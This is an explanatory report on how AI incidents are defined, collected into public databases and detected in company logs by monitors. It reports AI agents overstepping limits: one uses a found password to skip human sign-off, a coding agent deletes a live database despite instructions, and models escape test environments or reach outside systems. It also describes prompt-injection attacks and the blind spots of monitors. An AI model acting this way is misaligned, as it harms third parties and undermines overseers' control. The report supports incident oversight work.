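# Real-Time Monitoring of AI Incidents: How Platforms Work, What Existing Databases Cover, and What Cannot Be Shared

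## What AI incident monitoring is and who does it

AI incident monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or nearly cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) defines its purposes as finding out that something has gone wrong and keeping enough of the surrounding facts to work out why. An AI system's developer and deployer (the organisations that build it and put it to use) monitor it through logs and user complaints. Regulators and the operators of public databases monitor the whole field through news reports, submissions from the public and notices that companies must file by law. A monitoring platform brings such inputs together, turns them into comparable records, and alerts the people who need to act.

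An invented case shows how an event becomes a public record. A pharmacy chain uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, to process repeat prescriptions. On 3 March the agent misreads a doctor's note and approves a blood thinner at twice the right dose. The patient takes the tablets and is hospitalised with internal bleeding. The chain's software logs the approval immediately, but nobody looks at the log until 24 March, when a pharmacist follows up a complaint from the patient's family. On 31 March the chain informs the agent's developer and the health authority. A local newspaper runs the story on 12 May. On 20 May an editor at a public database reads the article, checks that the event isn't already recorded, and creates a record. In July the family sues and a national paper covers the lawsuit. The editor adds that article to the existing record because the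 lawsuit is a later stage of the same event.

### Incidents, hazards and near-misses

Hardly anyone would dispute that the pharmacy case is an AI incident, since a patient came to harm. The disagreements start when nobody does.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, ties the word to harm. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

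- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In this list, health includes mental health, and property includes a company's finances and reputation. Training a model on proprietary material can qualify as an incident before anyone has used the model. But an event is an incident only if the harm has already happened. The OECD calls an event or circumstance that only "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda put near-misses in that class.

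The AI Incident Database, a public collection with human editors, defines incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources document and do not rule on whether it is true. An event counts as near harm if the AI system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. It is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. In the pharmacy, the event would be an incident for this database if a cashier noticed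 the doubled dose and held back the tablets, but normally not if an automatic dose check inside the agent's own software caught it.

The same event can be an incident under one of these definitions but not the other. On 7 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. No collision or injury was reported. The AI Incident Database's editors filed the event as *Incident 1541* (2026), but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard.

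The OECD's automated news monitor gave the hazard label to a similar case, in which a Waymo car narrowly missed a toddler on a San Francisco crosswalk. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) mentions that the near-collision caused distress but concludes that no harm occurred. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, so a human reader could have argued for the incident label.

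So incident counts from the two collections do not measure the same thing. Both thresholds are defensible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make. Legislators have also chosen different thresholds. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm, whereas California's "critical safety incident" also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, even if no harm has occurred yet.

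Near-misses are evidence of weak points that have not yet caused harm. The main objection to collecting them is the work it creates for those who must report and those who must read the reports. Other high-risk industries collect near-misses routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines another kind of incident, which does not depend on harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guide mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

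Since September 2026, US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". NIST held a workshop on "AI Incident Management" in May 2026, but called it the *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) when it announced the published findings in November. In these documents "super intelligence" means the same as "AI", although most writing on AI safety uses it for a machine far more capable than people. An "SI control incident" is therefore a control incident that involves an AI agent.

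A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or secure human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

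By this definition, the pharmacy overdose was not a control incident, because the agent was doing its assigned job, though badly. Suppose instead that the agent finds a pharmacist's password in a shared file and uses it to sign off prescriptions that a human should have checked. All the doses are correct and no patient is harmed, so the OECD would classify the event as a hazard at most, but it is still a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications on the live State Department website after a practice form failed to load.

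The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide a line of text in a doctor's note telling the agent to send the tablets to another address. An agent that complies oversteps its operator's limits, but it is following the attacker's instructions, so the agencies do not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model in which someone has planted a backdoor.

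Such an attack is still an incident, but of a different kind. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*: attacks in which AI is the object, such as prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction, in which AI is the subject. The distinction is useful because an attack calls for better defences against outsiders, while an action that nobody instructed calls for close examination of the model and the limits around it. But to tell the two apart, an investigator needs a log of what the agent read as well as what it did.

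In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. An ordinary cybersecurity incident is one in which someone or something threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or breaks security rules. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server without direction from anyone. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident. If thieves steal the pharmacy's patient files, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident.

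### Monitoring, reporting, sharing and response

People often use "incident reporting" for four activities that differ in purpose and in who communicates with whom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, separated three of them in slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The table adds the fourth, monitoring.

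| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finding out that an incident has happened and keeping the facts that explain it | Continuous | Inward, from systems, users and the press to whoever monitors |
| Reporting to an authority | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a defined period | One way, typically from industry to the authority |
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Generally continuous | Two or more ways, among companies, researchers and governments |
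| Response | Containing the incident and repairing the damage | Real time, once someone has identified the incident | Two or more ways, among internal teams and affected parties |

In the pharmacy case, the pharmacist who followed up the complaint was monitoring, though at a late stage. The notice to the health authority was reporting. Switching off the agent and calling other patients whose doses had been doubled would be response. Information sharing would be the developer warning its competitors that agents misread a certain style of doctor's note. The developer could do this without naming the pharmacy or mentioning that anyone had been in hospital.

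In its slides, the Forum also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, which would give companies a reason to keep quiet, and against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have a stake in that advice. Its warning that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond is harder to dismiss, because a regulator can receive a complete notice on time while the agent continues to approve prescriptions.

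The term "reporting" has no settled meaning. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), and the report stage includes messages to affected parties and the public as well as to government.

### The chain from source to follow-up, and its delays

A monitoring platform works in six stages: sources, detection, matching, classification, alert and follow-up. Each stage takes time, and three delays matter most to the people affected. The detection delay runs from the event to its discovery, the notification delay from discovery until those who must know have been informed, and the publication delay from then until public disclosure. In the pharmacy, these delays were 21, 7 and 42 days.

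Detection delay and notification delay need different remedies. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of that was detection delay, which a stricter deadline for notices would not have shortened.

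"Real time" can mean something different at each stage of monitoring. At the source, telemetry (the logs and measurements that a running system produces) exists within a fraction of a second of an event. A news article takes hours at best, and a legal notice may take days or weeks.

Detection means picking out the items that may describe an incident. For detection inside a company, Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a system's inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. Only the filters are fast enough to stop a harmful output before it reaches anyone. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms don't show up in any one company's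 logs because the signs are spread among cloud providers, developers and the firms that build on their models.

Real-time monitoring is slower when it relies on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives tracking incidents "in real time" as the goal, and the software runs once a day on events from one to four days earlier. That is quick for a news monitor, but the delay is counted from the news coverage rather than the incident, so the overdose of 3 March would not have reached the monitor until mid-May.

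Matching is the step that establishes whether a report concerns a new event or one already on file. It benefits from waiting, because a platform that published on the first article would have less to compare. The OECD collects articles about an event for four days to give outlets time to cover it, and warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

Classification assigns each record a label, a type of harm and a severity. A language model can do this in seconds, while human editors work through a queue. A local television station reported the Phoenix robotaxi incident within the week, but the AI Incident Database did not create its record until 18 June, 162 days after the event. This lag is additional to the three delays, because the incident was already public. It also makes the most recent months look emptier on charts than they will a year later, because the editors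 date an incident by when it happened, where they can establish that.

An alert can be sent in seconds, but first someone has to do triage, which means separating real incidents from false alarms and judging how severe each one is. A more sensitive detector creates more triage work. Follow-up adds investigations, corrections and court rulings to the record, so its speed depends on how quickly the institutions involved act. In the pharmacy case, it took four months after the overdose just for the lawsuit to be filed.

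## How the public incident databases are compiled

Most public records of AI incidents begin as news articles, which databases turn into records in two main ways. At the AI Incident Database (AIID), people read each submission and decide how to handle it. At the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), software collects the articles, and language models sort and label them. Software can process far more of the world's news than human editors, who can read only a small fraction of it. But editors can check whether an article supports a record, and they would catch some of the software's mistakes.

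### Compilation by editors

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a spreadsheet in late 2018. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, supported the early work, and the database opened to the public in November 2020. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

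The word "incident" was chosen over several alternatives. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) told a US government workshop in May that "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" don't describe events, and "crash" and "catastrophe" are too specific.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. A reader who sees the local newspaper's 12 May article about the pharmacy overdose, for example, could paste its address into a web form, which also has fields for the title, author, publication date, full text and date of the incident. Software can fetch the text, but Atherton and McGregor tell people to treat the result as a draft and compare it with the original. The submission then joins a queue, which the database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists among the site's tools. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident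 Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 named submitters had sent in more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites.

An editor takes the submission from the queue and decides whether it describes an incident at all. For that, the answer to five questions has to be yes:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
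- Did the system help to cause what happened?
- Was there harm, or a credible near-harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

Causation is usually the hard part to judge. An event fails Atherton and McGregor's test if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The pharmacy overdose passes, because without the agent's misreading the patient would probably have received the right dose. A loss of staff data through ordinary, badly configured access controls fails, even if the company had gathered the data for an AI project. A chatbot outage normally fails the separate requirement of harm, even if thousands of users complain. If an article describes a danger but no event, the editor can file it as an "issue", which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.

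Next the editor searches for an existing record by company, system, place, court case and distinctive phrases. If the new article describes an event already on record, the editor adds it to that record. If another patient of the same chain receives a double dose a week later because the same agent made the same kind of mistake, the editor may file the second overdose as a "variant", which is a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. An editor who can't tell whether two reports describe the same event should keep the report and ask for a review.

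A database can contain one record for a large operation and others for its parts. For example, an editor might create one record for a month-long deepfake campaign and another for a single video in it that led to a police complaint. The same article can support both records. The number of records therefore does not exactly match the number of separate events.

The result is a numbered record with the source articles attached. The editor writes a description of about 500 characters and a title in the past tense, with "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are disputed. Other fields list the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The pharmacy record would be dated 3 March, the day of the overdose, because editors use a publication date only as a last resort.

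Atherton and McGregor prefer the first source to be a public document that establishes the event directly, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice. When sources are equally good, they choose the earliest one without a paywall. The editor must store the article's full text unchanged because the stored copy is the evidence.

Editors may also reclassify a record or remove it from the incident collection if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged.

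AI tools also help with this work, but an editor must open the source before using any quotation, date or web address that a tool has produced. The editor must also check that the source describes a video as AI-generated, because it may report only a suspicion or rely on unreliable detection software.

### Cases that do not fit a single record

These rules assume an event with a beginning, an end and a victim. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that were hard to record using the method, and many of the difficulties were not caused by careless reporting.

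In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start or end date. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations stopped because many children had gone into foster care. The number of incidents is also unclear, since an editor could create one record for the whole scandal or one for every family. The AIID has a single record, Incident 101.

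Repeated failures cause a similar problem. A chatbot with millions of users may give the same harmful answer to thousands of people, even if it does so only rarely. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of car crashes often contain no technical detail that would distinguish one crash from another. One AIID record covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. AIID introduced variants to link repeated failures without a full write-up for each.

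Some harm is visible only across a whole population. Incident 348 concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify a viewer who was harmed, but the recommendations may have harmed public debate. In 2024 the editors included such cases but admitted that they were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Atherton and McGregor published a stricter rule in October 2026, under which a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events counts as an issue rather than an incident. This difference matters when comparing older records with newer ones.

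Other facts, such as which version of a model was running, are available only to the company. Paeth and colleagues add that sometimes the company doesn't have them either, because it did not keep adequate logs or someone destroyed them. Even perfect logs may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, since that never took place. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would still leave gaps, and that a database should mark what is known and what is only likely. The AIID's basic record doesn't do this, although one of the optional classification schemes built on it does.

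### What a small staff can cover

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has been adding records faster during 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new records from November 2025 to January 2026. The next two roundups list 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July. By mid-November, the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1828, an increase of 210 in three and a half months, or about 60 a month.

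Those figures reflect which incidents editors added and when, and only loosely what happened in the world. Of the first 25 records in the February-to-April batch, 17 are dated before February. Other records in the batch cover a sinus operation in 2022 and a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić in 2023. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the Balkans feature heavily because the editor had been searching news and fact-checking services there for incidents that the database had missed.

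The records from Kosovo are an example of how much one search can shape the data. After fake videos appeared around the country's June 2026 election, Atherton read the local press and then worked backwards through earlier months (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). As a result, the May-to-July batch contains at least 15 records from Kosovo, the oldest dating from August 2025. A chart of incidents by country would show a sudden increase there. Atherton warns against interpreting the records as a real surge, but the warning is in a blog post, so someone using only the data could miss it.

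Databases compiled by editors typically fail in this way. The incidents editors record are usually well supported, but which ones they find depends on where they look and which languages they can search. The time it takes to add a case also varies. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, and the case was on the AIID's home page within about a week. The same page listed a Taiwanese romance scam that had begun in 2022 and led to indictments in early September.

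Few people are available to look for incidents. McGregor's workshop slides list one person, Daniel Atherton, as the editing team, alongside a wider community of contributors. At the time, the database held 6,173 source reports.

The databases are also short of money. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the existing databases depend mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers who enter data and irregular donations. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reports a tight budget and rising costs. In November 2025 the site sent out enough data to download the entire database nearly 80,000 times, and in December its hosting bill jumped. McGregor suspects that some of the November visitors were AI agents.

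McGregor doubts that charitable foundations are suited to funding upkeep and is looking to companies that sell governance and compliance services. One such company, Trustible, leads a one-year trial partnership. In return, sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". This may well be the most realistic way to keep the site running, but it also gives influence to firms whose sales depend on customers worrying about AI incidents. It would help if the database's operators published what the sponsors asked for and what was agreed.

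### Advice to companies and governments

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own catalogues. In June 2026, after eight years, McGregor wrote that this had not happened as hoped and offered advice to both groups.

A company knows more about its own failures than any journalist does, but a written account of harm can become evidence against it in court. Many companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purpose without using the word "harm". McGregor recommends that a company collect incidents internally and have its lawyers turn them into requirements for its engineers without adding to the company's legal exposure. In the pharmacy case, the agent's developer might end up with a rule that the agent must pass any handwritten dose to a pharmacist.

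McGregor thinks governments should begin with AI security incidents, in which somebody attacks an AI system. They already have institutions for this, such as the long-running public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept them. Collecting evidence of harmful products is much harder politically. McGregor also asks governments to label such data "AI security-incident data", so that nobody mistakes it for a record of AI harm in general.

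Both pieces of advice are practical, but each has a drawback. The rule about handwritten doses would make one company's agent safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from it and could repeat the mistake, which is the problem McGregor set out to solve in 2018. A government catalogue limited to security would include an attacker's instruction hidden in a doctor's note, but not an ordinary note that the agent misread. McGregor's May slides suggest that governments have their own reasons to record accidents and malfunctions too, because they use a great deal of AI themselves. They could start with their own agencies, without having to compel any company.

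### Automated news monitoring

The OECD launched AIM in 2023, using a trained classifier to pick out incidents from a feed of world news. It has since replaced the classifier with general-purpose language models. The feed comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that collects news articles and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event".

The OECD's figures for the size of this feed conflict. Its current description of the method gives over 150,000 articles a day, but at the launch the OECD wrote of 150,000 news sources and over one million stories a day. According to *Event Registry data*, an OECD note on the older method, the 150,000 daily articles are the ones in English. Most likely, then, Event Registry collects about a million stories a day in all languages from about 150,000 sources, with about 150,000 of those stories in English. A million stories would also be a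 more plausible total for that many sources, since it works out to about seven per source, whereas 150,000 would be only one, which is very few for a news outlet.

If AIM draws only on the English articles, it would miss a fake medical advertisement that only Albanian-language media reported. The OECD's current description doesn't make clear whether AIM has this limitation.

From the feed to the public display, an item passes through five steps:

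1. Event Registry tags each event with concepts, and AIM retrieves those with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". About 1,000 events a day get this far.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, processes the summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated.
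3. The same two models classify the individual articles, this time from their content. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are about a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the country, type of harm, severity and affected groups. It works from three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
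5. Software compares the new summary with those already in AIM and picks out the ten most similar. It does this by turning each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction (their "cosine similarity"). The o3-mini model then judges whether any of the ten belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new record.

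The first step could miss the pharmacy overdose. If the local paper wrote about a "computer error" and never mentioned AI, the event might not get an AI tag, and no later step could recover it. If the paper did mention AI, a record would probably appear within days of the article. The July lawsuit would then enter the process as a new event, and only the fifth step, which compares summaries, could prevent a second record.

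Visitors to the public display can filter records by country, industry, severity and other fields. Each label comes with an AI-generated explanation, which helps readers spot errors. The OECD's software labelled one account of job losses an incident even though its explanation described the account as "unverified and anonymous". The stated reason was that the account clearly linked AI to harm. An AIID editor would have had to consider whether the evidence was adequate. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say, and it describes no step in which a person checks the labels.

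The hazard label is also very broad. The OECD's software applied it to a story about the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons because these could plausibly lead to injury or death, although nothing had gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with any particular weapon. The explanation for that label also mentions two categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", that are missing from the published method, so the OECD seems to give its models fuller instructions than it has described.

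Automated monitoring typically errs by recording too much, adding thinly sourced claims, general worries and duplicate records of old events. It can also miss many incidents, but this happens at the start of the process, when the tags and the choice of news sources determine what the models process.

The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards AIM records each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. Thirty a day since November 2024 would have come to more than 20,000 by mid-September 2026, but the OECD's display then showed about 17,048 records, including those from earlier years. So 30 can't be the long-run average of records that stay in the monitor, though it may be right for recent months or for items before merging.

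### The change of method in November 2024

Before November 2024, AIM used a model trained specifically to detect AI incidents. It processed single sentences that mentioned two named things, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. A second model then used that sentence and the two after it to assign the severity, type of harm and affected groups.

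The OECD published test scores for these models. For detecting incidents, precision (the share of flagged items that are incidents) was 89%, and recall (the share of incidents that the model flags) was 90%. The second model scored lower, with precision and recall both at 76% for severity and 57% for type of harm.

The 89% precision may not hold for the live monitor, because precision depends on how rare incidents are, and the test set contained a much larger share of real incidents than a day's news does. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards, and that a model catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would then flag about 50 false items along with nine real ones, a precision of about 15%. The high recall covers only sentences in the test set, so it doesn't account for incidents that the press never reported.

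The new method improves on the old one by processing whole articles as well as summaries and by applying the OECD's own definitions of incident and hazard. The old system used a looser definition from Event Registry that included AI systems merely departing from their expected performance. The old system also counted simple statistical credit scoring as AI. But the OECD's description of the new method includes no precision or recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy has improved.

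The change also caused a break in the data. Until the OECD finishes relabelling the older records with the new method, a rise or fall around November 2024 may come from the software alone. Later model changes may have caused smaller breaks. The OECD must have changed at least one model after the new method began, because OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025.

### AIAAIC and the Agent Incident Registry

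The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is also curated by hand from public sources. It is broader than the AIID because it includes algorithms and automation that are not AI, and controversies as well as incidents. For example, a public dispute over a hospital's plan to let an agent approve prescriptions might qualify before the agent had approved any. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists risk, harm, sector, system and governance as the main things that AIAAIC's curators record.

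Kumar and colleagues built their own registry because none of the general collections consistently records how an AI agent failed. Their registry, published in September 2026, has 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates removed 115. Each record needs a source that they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that shows the event happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

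Every record has to cover a set of fields about the failure, and where the source is silent, the curators must enter "unknown":

- **Causal role:** whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, or produced something on which a person then acted
- **Autonomy:** how independently the agent acted in this event, whatever its marketing promised
- **Capabilities and surface:** what the agent could do, and what kind of system it was, such as a coding agent or a browser agent
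- **Trigger:** what set the event off, for example a hidden instruction, a malicious add-on, or nothing from outside at all
- **Guardrails:** which safeguards were in place and whether the agent got past them
- **Outcome:** whether a real party suffered a consequence, or someone only showed that it could happen

The last field separates two well-known cases from 2025. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts this as realised harm. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, but no customer is known to have lost anything, so the registry lists that case as a demonstration. Of the 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. The OECD would class most of the others as hazards, and the AIID would class them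 as issues.

The registry shows people who test agents what their tests leave out. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants an instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database without being told to.

The required fields have been hard to fill. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report whether the safeguards worked. The field for what access the agent had to its tools is "unknown" in every record. Better curation won't fill these gaps, because the answers are in the deployer's logs rather than in public sources. The labels also call for caution, because one curator made or settled the first set and the second reviewer could see them while checking. Another reason for caution is that the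 employer of Kumar and colleagues sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

None of these collections is fully independent of the others, so when two agree, both may reflect one editor's decision. The registry's curators searched incident databases and relied on AIID summaries for some events outside the English-speaking world. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to reclassify AIID records, so it also lacks any incidents the AIID's editors missed.

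| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents |
| Source | Public submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news | News articles from Event Registry | Public sources | 17 kinds of public source, including other incident databases |
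| Method | Human editors, with some AI assistance | Language models | Human curators | One curator and a second reviewer |
| Size | About 1,800 records (November 2026) | About 17,000 incidents and hazards (September 2026) | Not established | 487 records (September 2026) |
| Update speed | Continuous, with a lag of days to years | Daily, for events one to four days old | As curators add entries | Published version ends on 5 September 2026 |
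| Access | Free website and full download | Free website with filters | Public website | Project website, with a dataset accompanying the paper |

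## Detecting incidents from the logs of AI systems

The curators of the Agent Incident Registry had to enter "unknown" in many fields because the answers were in companies' logs. Companies can also use those logs to find incidents that no journalist has heard of, and to find them sooner. In the pharmacy case, the doubled dose was in the logs on 3 March, ten weeks before the newspaper story. But nearly everything in such logs is harmless, so companies have to look for a handful of events among millions.

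### How a company searches its own logs

A session is one continuous run of an AI system, such as a conversation or an agent's work on a single task. Fast classifiers, which are small models or sets of rules, check sessions while they are still running, so they must work within moments and without information about how the session will end. The AI developer Anthropic built one for its test environments after several incidents in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it looks for a model that is trying to break out of a test or has unexpectedly gained internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The pharmacy could use a similar check to hold any approval that doubles a patient's previous dose.

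The slower classifiers that re-examine flagged sessions can use a larger model and process the whole session. For example, a doctor may have intended a doubled dose, and a slower check could compare the note with the patient's history before anyone phones the pharmacist. But the patient may already have the tablets by then, unless the company holds the action until the check finishes.

Periodic reviews of stored logs include sessions that no classifier flagged. They can reveal patterns across many sessions, such as an agent doubling the dose whenever one clinic uses a certain abbreviation. They also let a company look for problems that nobody had thought of when the sessions took place.

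However, many reviews cover only a sample of sessions. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the session records. Sampling works well for measuring common problems but often misses rare ones. If a review covers a random 10% of sessions, it has a 10% chance of including a one-off incident. If the same mistake occurs in 20 separate sessions, the chance of including at least one is 88%.

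Companies also learn of incidents from users, staff, outside researchers and anyone the system has affected. A good report lets the company find the right session quickly. OpenAI, for example, lets users include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a reporting channel that is also open to affected third parties, since an agent may harm someone who isn't a customer.

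In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The company's own monitoring had not flagged this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

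The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had the logs because it was running the tests itself, whereas most outsiders see only the effects of an incident.

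### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them contain a real incident. Its fast classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 200 full-time staff.

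The company then adds a slower classifier, which keeps 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 true alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in 13 is a real incident, and two or three people could check them all.

| Alerts per day | True | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast classifier | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the slower classifier, with independent errors | About 8.6 | About 100 | 8% |
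| After the slower classifier, if it keeps 10% of false alerts | About 8.6 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |

The slower classifier discards a real incident about every two days, in addition to the one a day that the fast classifier misses. Only a periodic review or a report from a person can recover incidents from either group.

The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers err independently. This means that the slower classifier is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless session because the fast one did, and that real incidents the fast one catches are no easier or harder for the slower one to catch than other incidents. In practice, both often misjudge the same sessions. Any classifier could flag a pharmacists' training exercise about overdoses, for example. If the slower classifier keeps 10% of the false alerts, the team has ten times as many to check, as the table's last row shows. A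 company can avoid this assumption by testing the slower classifier on sessions that the fast one has already flagged, since those are the only sessions it will have to classify.

The company could instead try to improve the fast classifier, but its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for even half of its alerts to be real. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would normally miss more incidents.

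Recall is harder to measure than false alarms, because missed incidents produce no alerts. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions hardly helps when missed incidents are rare. If one unflagged session in 10 million contains a missed incident, a sample of 10,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of including one. Companies therefore need to test their monitors on known or staged incidents. The two practices under "Detect" in the federal guide from NIST, NSA and CISA are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors.

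### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's log searches in 2026 used a similar two-step design. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, Anthropic looked for similar cases. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (full session records) of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

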